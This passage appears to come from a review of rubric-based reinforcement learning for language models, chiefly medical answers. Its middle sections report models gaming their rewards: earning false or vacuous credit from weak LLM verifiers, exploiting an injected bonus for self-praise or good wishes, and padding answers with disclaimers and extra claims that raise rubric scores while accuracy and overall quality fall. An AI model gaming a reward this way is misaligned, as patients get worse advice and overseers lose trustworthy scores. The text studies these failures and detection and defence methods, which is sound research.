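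Tie-breaking has a surprisingly large effect on IFEval, given that only 847 of 15,456 groups tied and the judge found a consistent winner in just 90 of those. Zhu and colleagues saw the benefit at four stages of training, but they trained each version only once, so part of the difference may be chance.

### Separating excellent answers from good ones

As training improves a model, the rubric has to distinguish between answers that are all fairly good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors in ranking the best answers do the most damage. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is

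P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the likelihood of an answer with a reward of 0.9, relative to one with a reward of 0.5, by about 55. The model therefore comes to write mostly the highest-scoring answers.

Suppose a rubric ranks the worse half of answers correctly but ranks the better half in reverse. The highest reward then goes to an answer of middling quality, and heavy training makes such answers increasingly common. If the rubric instead reverses only the worse half, the best answer still gets the highest reward.

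Zhang and colleagues refine rubrics by giving a model the two answers that currently score highest and having it add or change criteria to separate them. In one example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the model added a criterion that only one of them met, which was to say that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis.

| Health rubrics | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
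|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs from various strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The number and variety of answers mattered as well as their quality. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also decided which answers won. This favors the method in the first column of results, but scores based on physicians' criteria in HealthBench show a similar pattern.

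Even the refined rubrics were poor at ranking good answers. They agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 47.9% of answer pairs from a strong model, up from 40.3% for the initial rubrics. They often gave two good answers the same score, and these ties counted as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean they did worse than guessing.

### Revising criteria during training

A designer who writes a rubric before training can't anticipate everything the model will learn to do. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a chemistry question whose rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about acids gets the same full score as one without the remark.

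The OnlineRubrics method adds criteria throughout training. It pairs answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version, and a second model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. By default, it compares eight pairs per prompt, produces about eight new criteria, and adds them to the human-written ones before the model's next update.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Each mark is 0 or 1, so missing criteria can change an answer's total by at most their combined weight. The error this causes in the training update is at most proportional to that weight. Leaving out the chest-pain penalty of 8 could distort training up to four times as much as leaving out the advice not to drive, which is worth 2.

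Adding the new criteria to human-written rubrics raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 55.0%. The gains on expert questions were smaller, from 39.2% to 41.5% on the researchers' own rubrics and from 36.2% to 38.1% on GPQA-Diamond.

Shao and colleagues' system, DR Tulu, also revises its criteria, using evidence that the policy finds on the web. At each step, a model reads the policy's answers and search results, then writes positive criteria for new strengths and negative criteria for new faults. The system then removes any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keeps the criteria whose scores vary most.

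Removing such a criterion doesn't immediately affect GRPO, because the criterion adds the same number of points to every answer. But if every answer tells the patient to call an ambulance and the system drops the criterion that rewards this advice, a later model could stop giving it without losing any reward. DR Tulu reduces this risk by keeping its initial criteria permanently.

DR Tulu's HealthBench score rose from 38.1 to 52.8 over the full reinforcement learning run. Revising the criteria explains only part of this gain, since the average score across several benchmarks was at most two points lower when the model was trained without revision. Revision also makes the reward harder to interpret, because a score of 0.7 late in training may be based on different criteria from a score of 0.7 at the start. To tell whether the answers have improved, a designer also needs a score based on fixed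 criteria.

### What a list can miss

Adding up points assumes that each part of an answer has the same value whatever the rest of the answer says. This fails for the plain answer about chest pain, which gets 8 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance but also tells the patient when to cancel it. A doctor would read the two instructions together, as advice that could leave a patient at home during a heart attack.

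*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) makes this objection about creative writing, arguing that a weighted average can't recover how the parts of a work interact. Some designers try to write criteria that cover these interactions. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) call for criteria that check whether the parts of an answer connect and support each other, rather than merely whether the answer mentions something. For the chest-pain question, one such criterion could be "Nothing in the answer weakens the advice to call an ambulance." Marking it takes more judgement than finding a single statement, so the judge may make more mistakes.

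A sum can also give very different answers the same reward. With a penalty of −6, both chest-pain answers get 0.70, one for incomplete advice and the other for complete advice with a dangerous error. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a statistical model from educational testing:

P(an answer meets a criterion) = Φ(a(z − b))

Here z is the quality of the answer, b is the difficulty of the criterion, and a measures how well the criterion separates good answers from poor ones. The function Φ rises from 0 to 1. The reward is roughly the value of z that best explains all the marks, so two answers with the same number of points can get different rewards.

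In a test on one small model, with one training run per method, training with this method produced answers that met 1.7 percentage points more criteria on average than training with the weighted sum. The method assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion. That may not hold for a rubric that rewards both medical detail and plain wording, since adding detail can make an answer harder to read.

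Experts may also recognize quality that they can't put into a list. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with practicing lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three levels of quality by varying its instructions. The lawyers scored some of the work with rubrics written by other legal experts, and judged the rest by choosing the better of two documents.

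The comparisons recovered the intended order far better than the rubrics, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15, and took less than half the time. LLM judges showed the same pattern. With only three levels, swapping two neighboring ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so these averages exaggerate the difference between individual judgements. A single comparison favored the better document 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores.

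The study seriously challenges rubrics, but it doesn't show that comparisons would make a better reward for medical accuracy. The researchers used instructions to create the differences in quality, and those instructions may have affected the general impression of a document more than its individual facts. They also didn't train a model on either kind of judgement. In medicine, a fluent answer can win a comparison despite a dangerous error, whereas a criterion can direct the judge to that error.

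Designers can use comparisons to find out what a rubric lacks. If physicians consistently prefer one of two answers that the rubric scores equally, designers can ask them why and turn their reasons into criteria. Preferences the physicians can't explain will stay out of the rubric, though a reward model trained on their choices might still capture them.

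## What do models exploit when they are trained on rubrics?

A model trained on rubrics can raise its reward in two ways without writing better answers. The judge can mistakenly give it credit for criteria that its answers don't meet, or its answers can meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. A better judge can fix only the first problem, so a designer needs to know how much each one contributes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured them separately.

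### Two verifiers and a panel

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. In separate runs, they trained it on 19,806 science prompts. An LLM judge, which they call a verifier, graded the responses on the rubric criteria. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The two runs were otherwise identical.

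A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, provided the reference score by grading the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's grades did not influence training. On medical answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. The errors of GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier, more often favored the model. It wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of criteria and wrongly withheld it on 6.8%.

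The researchers checked the panel against medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 pairs of an answer and a criterion. The panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, only about four points more than the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, which scored 76.3. This check used answers from older models and rubrics from another collection, so the scores may differ for the answers in the experiment.

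### Credit for criteria that answers don't meet

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the model answer 300 test prompts. They looked for criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one, and calculated how many of these the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

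If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three models on the panel reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two models reject doesn't count toward the rate, so the measure is conservative.

| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak verifier, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credits. This rate leaves out criteria that the model already met, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the reward was false. Some of the rise in this rate may also come from chance, because when real improvement slows, a larger share of the new credits comes from borderline verdicts that change between checkpoints.

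The answers also stopped improving when scored on the full rubrics. The panel's average reward for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the same model rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200 and then fell to 27.7. Training with the weak verifier therefore still improved the model, but about a fifth of the HealthBench gain disappeared as training continued. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 31.6 on HealthBench.

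When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

To see how the verifiers go wrong, suppose a patient writes, "I take metformin for diabetes and I've been vomiting since last night. Should I still take my tablets?" The usual advice is to pause metformin until the patient can eat and drink normally, because dehydration while taking it can lead to lactic acidosis, a rare but dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

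Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the descriptions into three types. The table illustrates each type with the metformin question.

| Type of error | Criterion | What the answer says | Share of wrong credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | Says to pause metformin and when to restart it | "Pause your metformin." | 36.0% |
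| Treating something implied as stated | Says to get urgent help if the patient can't keep fluids down | "Dehydration can become serious." | 34.6% |
| Matching too loosely | Warns about lactic acidosis | "Watch out for low blood sugar." | 29.4% |

Any of these could matter to the patient. Someone who reads only "Pause your metformin" might stay off it for weeks.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Both verifiers made them even though their instructions said to give credit only if the answer met every part of a criterion. In about a third of all cases, the criterion had two parts and the answer contained only one. Splitting such criteria in two might prevent many of these errors, though the researchers didn't test this.

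### Credit that survives deletion

*MetaRubric*, a paper from October 2026, examines a more extreme version of this failure called "vacuous credit", which a judge gives for something absent from the answer. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

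The researchers tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic sentences and kept the required content, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was therefore only 11 points lower when the required content was deleted than when generic sentences were. If some edits left traces of the required content, the judges would look worse than they are, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the result.

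One vacuous credit, meaning reward for something an answer doesn't say, can make training reinforce an answer it should discourage. Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and 0.2 of the last reward is vacuous credit. GRPO gives the last answer an advantage of +1, so training makes it more likely. With the correct reward of 0.4, its advantage would be about −1.4, and training would make it less likely.

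The *MetaRubric* experiments also suggest that using a newer small judge doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers trained a model on HealthBench with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the reward rose while three stronger models gave the answers lower scores, as also happened with GPT-4o-mini.

### Adding a known flaw to the judge

In ordinary training, a judge has many flaws at once, and nobody knows exactly when a model starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a flaw of their own:

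R = judge's score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a certain format, good wishes to the reader, and the model's praise of its own answer. The researchers could compare the reward with the score before the bonus, although that score still came from a flawed LLM judge.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a bonus for each feature on two tasks, HealthBench and instruction following. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature while the score without the bonus leveled off or fell. They suspect that in the other two runs, the feature was too rare for the model to discover. If no answer in a group contains the feature, none earns the bonus, and training can't reinforce the feature.

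On HealthBench, the model began to exploit good wishes at about step 68, certain words at step 91 and self-praise at step 460. To explain such differences, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps and divided the odds that a good answer had the feature by the odds that a poor one did. On the instruction task, this ratio was 1.09 for certain words, which the model exploited from step 116, and 0.53 for self-praise, which it exploited from step 478. A model finds a flaw sooner when the feature already tends to appear in good answers, because the ordinary reward reinforces both together. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that a designer who checks a judge on ordinary answers can miss the flaws that models exploit first, because features that accompany quality look harmless in those answers.

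The late flaw, the bonus for self-praise, did the most damage. Training with it lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1. Training with the bonus for good wishes raised the score to 43.2, and training without any bonus raised it to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues also built an LLM agent to find the point where hacking begins. The agent saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, and then narrowed down when the change happened. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

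### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

The second failure that Mahmoud and colleagues studied remains even when the verifier applies the rubric well. They had the panel of three judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier to those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

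The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on separate qualities, again without the rubrics.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training made the answers more complete but worse in every other respect. It also lengthened them from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

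The fall in factual correctness may reflect longer answers, because the rating scale counts errors. A 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four, so a longer answer gets a lower rating even if the same share of its claims is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues also extracted the claims from answers at eight stages of training. As the answers to a given prompt met more of the criteria for including something, the number of incorrect claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but their share did not (−0.01). The model probably made more errors because it made more claims rather than because each claim became less reliable, but a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements.

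The judges without rubrics weren't neutral either. Their instructions told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and scoring for conciseness and relevance also penalizes extra material. Part of the reversal therefore comes from how differently the two sets of instructions treat length. Neither set shows which answer a patient would find more useful.

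The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench conversations, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41 and safety didn't fall. The judges without rubrics preferred the original model in 57% of the 718 conversations where both methods produced a winner.

### Many rewards for including, few for leaving out

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the rubrics themselves caused the decline. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics by what the verifier had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a clear layout, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria about faults, such as false statements or invented details, made up only 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

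This imbalance arises because an expert can list what a good answer about metformin should mention, but nobody can list every way an answer could mislead. Physicians' rubrics are more balanced, though still uneven. On HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight rewards including something and 22.5% concerns faults.

Suppose a rubric has 100 points, and an answer gets 9 of them if it contains no false statements. A new paragraph would earn 5 points by covering something else on the rubric, but it has a 30% chance of introducing an error. Adding it gains 5 − 0.3 × 9 = 2.3 points on average. Once the answer contains an error, it has already lost the 9 points, so another such paragraph gains the full 5 no matter how many errors it adds.

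The trained model's answers changed as expected under this account. The share of criteria they met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for criteria about including something and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for criteria about faults. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any health answer.

The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They didn't train a model on rubrics with more weight on faults, which would be the most direct test. They ran each set-up only once and tested models above 7 billion parameters only for exploitation of the weak verifier. Every judgement of quality came from language models, which may share preferences or errors. The experiment is good evidence that a rubric score and a general judgement can move in opposite directions, but weaker evidence about how often this would happen with a frontier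 model and carefully written rubrics.

### Better verifiers and earlier stopping

The most obvious remedy is to use a stronger verifier. This kept the exploitation rate low in both subjects and reduced the fall in overall quality, as judged without rubrics, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But a stronger verifier costs more for every answer in training, and it can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

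A designer who can only afford a weak verifier can stop training before the damage builds up. Finding the right moment normally takes a panel of expensive judges. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge at all. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers to a prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the model finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

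gap = average per token of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt and rubric)]

If the model gives the tokens a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log(0.40/0.50), or about −0.22. If the probability without the rubric rises to 0.48, the gap shrinks to about −0.04. A gap near zero means that the model now writes much the same way without the rubric as with it.

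The answers written with the rubric make a good standard because the panel rated them highly throughout. Even before training, the medical model earned a panel reward of 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest reward it reached through training without it. With weak verifiers, the gap stopped closing midway through training, at about the time the panel's reward peaked. The correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was at least 0.91 in all four main runs.

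The practical benefit was small in these experiments. Across three model sizes, the checkpoint with the smallest gap had a panel reward at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint, while the checkpoint with the highest training reward was 0.45% to 1.81% below. The gap also can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric, because it uses answers written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal. With the strong verifier, the gap kept improving almost to the end of training, yet the judges without rubrics preferred the original model.

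### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make shortcuts earn less reward by removing a random 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to that prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons between them stay fair.

On average, this leaves the direction of training unchanged, but it adds noise to any advantage that depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer beats the rest of its group on eight criteria and another does so on only one. If half the criteria are removed at random, the first answer still leads on about four, but the second has a 50% chance of losing its whole lead. The researchers suggest that this slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows broad improvement, though they haven't shown that this is why the method works.

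They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, for a reference score. The table shows this score for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA, a set of research questions, for science.

| Training | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubrics | 31.2 | 28.2 |
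| Medical, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubrics | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and it barely changed the best medical score. In both subjects, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a better model than using dropout and training past the peak. Dropout is therefore most useful when the designer can't tell where the peak is. With 60% of the medical criteria dropped, the late average was slightly lower than without dropout.

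Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make dropout less effective. If two criteria are almost the same and each is dropped independently half the time, both are dropped only 25% of the time. A version that drops similar criteria together did better in both subjects and at every model size. But neither version can add a penalty that the rubric lacks. In medicine, dropout may also remove the only criterion about a serious danger from half the training steps, so a designer might want to exempt such criteria.

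### Attacking the rubric before training

A designer can also look for gaps in a rubric before a model exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a loop of language models. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For the metformin question, it might give all the required advice and then add, "When you restart, take a double dose to catch up." A second model confirms that the defect is real and serious. A third revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks, and a fourth checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria. The loop runs for up to seven rounds.

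The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. These rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The figure dropped to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing defective answers. On the one test for which the researchers give figures, the average number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement seems to come from better criteria rather than longer lists.

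Models trained on the repaired rubrics got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style, but many of the margins over the best competitor were small. The tests covered general requests, not medical training, and the researchers didn't track hacking as training went on. In medicine, the method would depend on whether the second model can detect medical errors. If it classifies doubling the dose as harmless, for example, it won't fix the gap in the rubric that allows this error.

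### Requiring evidence for each credit

*MetaRubric* changes how the judge gives credit. For each criterion, the judge provides three scores between 0 and 1, and the lowest one counts:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction is the usual judgment of whether the answer meets the criterion. Coverage is whether the answer contains the required information or action, and support is whether the evidence backs it up. If a criterion requires the answer to say when to restart metformin, an answer that gives no time should score low on coverage. One that gives the wrong time can score high on coverage but should score low on satisfaction. The reward also falls if the answer as a whole makes unsupported claims or contains padding.

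The same judge provides all three scores, so if it credits an answer with content that isn't there, the error may affect all three. As a partial safeguard, a separate small model answers multiple-choice questions using only the answer being scored, and its results form part of the reward. The method also revises the wording and weights of the criteria during training.

On HealthBench-Hard's accuracy criteria, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 10.6 after ordinary GRPO training and 13.0 with *MetaRubric*. Removing *MetaRubric*'s evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, and removing its rubric revisions lowered it by 3.2. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.3 without any of these additions, although *MetaRubric* did better on two other models. The evidence checks probably help, but their share of the improvement is uncertain because each result comes from one training run.

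### HealthBench Professional and answer length

Longer answers gain points on most rubrics, so some evaluations now correct for length. The best-known medical example is HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians wrote the conversations, which cover consultations, documentation and medical research, and scored the answers in several stages. In about a third of the examples, the physicians were trying to expose a model's weaknesses.

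Several stages of review can catch one physician's mistake, and deliberate attacks can uncover faults that the rubric should cover. OpenAI also has physicians review models' outputs, identify ways they fail and develop criteria, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. This is a human version of the attack-and-repair loop in which physicians confirm each defect.

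At the launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the test and used it on its own models. The physicians' low score may also partly reflect what rubrics reward, since a doctor who answers a colleague in three correct sentences leaves out much that a list of criteria could include.

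Later comparisons use length-adjusted scores. Vellum, an AI software company, lists 63.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. These figures don't support a firm ranking. OpenAI revised its HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra on September 22, 2026, because of a misconfigured evaluation, so 63.4 may be out of date. LLM Reference, a site that collects model scores, warns that Anthropic's own HealthBench scoring isn't comparable with OpenAI's.

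Length adjustment can raise a score as well as lower it. On the original HealthBench, a preview version of GPT-5.6 wrote answers that averaged 1,764 characters, and the adjustment appears to have raised its score from 55.6 to 57.0, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench* page.

A designer who used such an adjustment in a reward would have to choose a penalty per character. The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong verifier gained 9.6 points on HealthBench while its answers grew by about 1,400 characters. Canceling that gain would require a penalty of about 7 points per 1,000 characters. A penalty that large would also discourage useful explanations, such as what lactic acidosis is or why a patient should pause metformin. It would hardly discourage the advice to take a double dose, which adds only one short sentence.

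## How should accuracy and clarity be combined in one reward?

GRPO normally needs a single number for each answer, so a designer who has separate scores for accuracy and clarity must combine them. The rule for combining them determines how much accuracy a model may give up to become clearer, so choosing it requires a judgement about which losses are acceptable.

### One set of scores, three winners

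Suppose a patient asks, "My doctor wants me to take a statin for my cholesterol. Do I really need it?" A model writes three answers, and the designer gives each one a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and another for clarity.

- **Answer A** describes the benefits and side effects correctly, but in the language of a medical journal.
- **Answer B** is very easy to read, but it tells the patient to stop the tablets once the cholesterol level is normal. The level usually rises again after that.
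- **Answer C** is fairly plain and mostly right, but it doesn't tell the patient to report unexplained muscle pain.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Average | Product | Clarity if accuracy is at least 0.95, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.44 | **0.45** |
| B | 0.60 | 1.00 | **0.80** | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | **0.62** | 0 |

B has the highest average, C has the highest product, and only A meets the minimum for accuracy. If these answers form a GRPO group and the reward is the average, B gets an advantage of +0.83 and A gets −1.41. Training then makes B's wrong advice more likely and A's accurate answer less likely.

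With an equal-weight average, a gain of 0.1 in clarity always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in accuracy, however inaccurate the answer already is. Changing the weights changes how much clarity is needed to offset that loss. B scores highest if accuracy has less than 52% of the weight, C between 52% and 66%, and A above 66%.

If the reward is the product of the accuracy and clarity scores, halving either score halves the reward. Multiplying them also assumes that a zero on either scale means the answer has no value. Setting a minimum accuracy of 0.95 assumes that this score separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, and that accuracy is measured precisely enough to show which side an answer is on. Under this rule, an accuracy of 0.94 counts as no better than 0.60.

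The winner can also change if the clarity judge uses a different range of scores. Suppose another judge ranks the answers in the same order but never gives a score below 0.6, so A, B and C get 0.78, 1.00 and 0.91. A now has both the highest average and the highest product. A designer should therefore show physicians and patients real answers like these, ask which they would accept, and check that the rule's ranking matches their choices.

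### Adding and multiplying

A weighted sum is the most common rule. Nasimov, Abdusalomov and colleagues (2025), in *PatientEase*, used one to train a system that rewrites rehabilitation instructions for patients:

R = α × exp(−FKGL/τ) + β × similarity of meaning + γ × P(new text follows from the original)

A second model estimates the probability in the last term. The constant τ controls how quickly the readability reward falls as the grade rises. Nasimov and colleagues don't report the values of τ or the three weights, although these determine how much accuracy the system can trade for a lower grade. If τ were 10 and the weights were equal, going from grade 6 to grade 2 would add 0.27 to the reward, enough to offset a fall in the last term from 0.92 to 0.65.

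The last term can detect false additions, but it may miss omissions, because a text that leaves something out can still follow from the original. In one published example, "a graduated resistance training protocol" becomes "light strength exercises", which omits the instruction to increase the resistance in steps.

Even so, reinforcement learning lowered the average reading level of the system's rewrites from grade 7.6 to grade 5.9, and raised their score on a check of whether they followed from the originals from 85.1% to 92.1%. The reward used similar measures to the evaluation, so these scores probably overstate the improvement, but people's ratings of simplicity also rose, from 3.9 to 4.6 out of 5.

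When scores are added, a very high score on one quality can compensate for a very low score on another. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) avoided this by multiplying scores for simplicity, fluency and salience to reward a small model they trained to simplify news paragraphs. To measure salience, they had another model fill in words blanked out of the original paragraph, using only the simplified version.

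A version of the model trained without the fluency score in its reward broke sentences into fragments such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated." Another, trained without the salience score, dropped facts, including the name of the planet the rover was on.

Laban and colleagues also multiplied the reward by two pass-or-fail checks, which they call guardrails. The simplified paragraph had to be between 60% and 150% of the original's length, and it could not include a person, place or other entity that wasn't in the original. Failing either check set the reward to zero. In a test with human readers, the model's texts helped people complete a comprehension task 18% faster on average, with no loss of accuracy.

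A medical version could reject any drug name missing from the source, but it would also reject helpful additions, such as the brand name "Lipitor" for atorvastatin. Laban and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when a writer replaces "La Paz" with "Bolivia". The check also wouldn't detect the error in answer B, which uses the right names but gives the wrong advice. If every answer in a group fails a check, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

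Rahman and colleagues used a harmonic mean to combine readability with their other rewards for cancer texts. Like a product, it favors balanced scores. For the statin answers, it gives C 0.79, B 0.75 and A 0.61.

### What a weight does in training

The weights in a reward formula can be a poor predictor of what a model learns. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained separate reward models for irrelevant or repetitive text, for false or unverifiable statements, and for missing information. They used them to train a policy to write long answers to factual questions from passages supplied with each question.

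Separate models made the judgements easier to learn. The model for missing information predicted human comparisons correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a reward model for overall preference. Annotators took about six minutes per question to give the detailed feedback, the same as for overall preferences.

Wu and colleagues then changed only the weight on relevance. The table shows the share of text that the reward models classified as free of each kind of error.

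| Weight on relevance | Free of relevance errors | Free of factual errors | Length compared with the middle setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 111% |

Rewarding relevance more strongly made the answers less factual, apparently because the model answered directly instead of drawing on the passages. Removing the factual reward lowered the share of sentences free of factual errors from 82.5% to 64.0% on a separate set of questions. The reward models that guided training also produced these figures, but the researchers read 30 sets of answers themselves and saw the trade-off between relevance and factual accuracy in 24.

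In the main set-up, a sentence could earn more for relevance than for facts, even though relevance had a weight of 0.3 and facts had a weight of 0.5. The factual reward applied once per sentence, while the relevance reward applied to each part of a sentence, so a sentence with two parts could earn 0.6 for relevance and only 0.5 for facts.

Even with equal weights, clarity has more influence than accuracy on the statin answers' average scores because it varies more among them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) addresses this by computing a separate GRPO advantage for each reward and then adding the advantages. Before a final rescaling, A gets −0.11, B gets −0.12 and C gets +0.23, so C ranks first instead of B.

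Their method also preserves differences that ordinary GRPO loses. Suppose one answer fails both an accuracy check and a clarity check, and a second answer passes at least one. GRPO gives the first an advantage of −1 and the second +1, whether the second passes one check or both. With separate advantages, passing both earns +2 instead of +1. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves more generally that when GRPO adds the rewards first, it cannot distinguish answers with the same weighted sum.

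However, separate advantages give a tiny gap in accuracy, which may be only noise, as much influence as a large gap in clarity.

Other recent methods adjust how the rewards interact during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts weight toward rewards that the model has not yet mastered, and *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for whether rewards tend to rise together or trade off. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies each reward mainly to the words it concerns, and reports faster learning on database queries, detailed instructions and tool use. In a health answer, a clarity penalty could then fall on "myopathy" and an accuracy penalty on the advice to stop the tablets. The omission in answer C would be harder to penalize this way, because C contains no words about muscle pain.

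Designers can also give less weight to criteria that a judge scores unreliably. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules. They calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is low when most ratings have the same value and high when the ratings are spread evenly. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the answer that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.96 in one dataset. Li and colleagues therefore set the weight of rule k to

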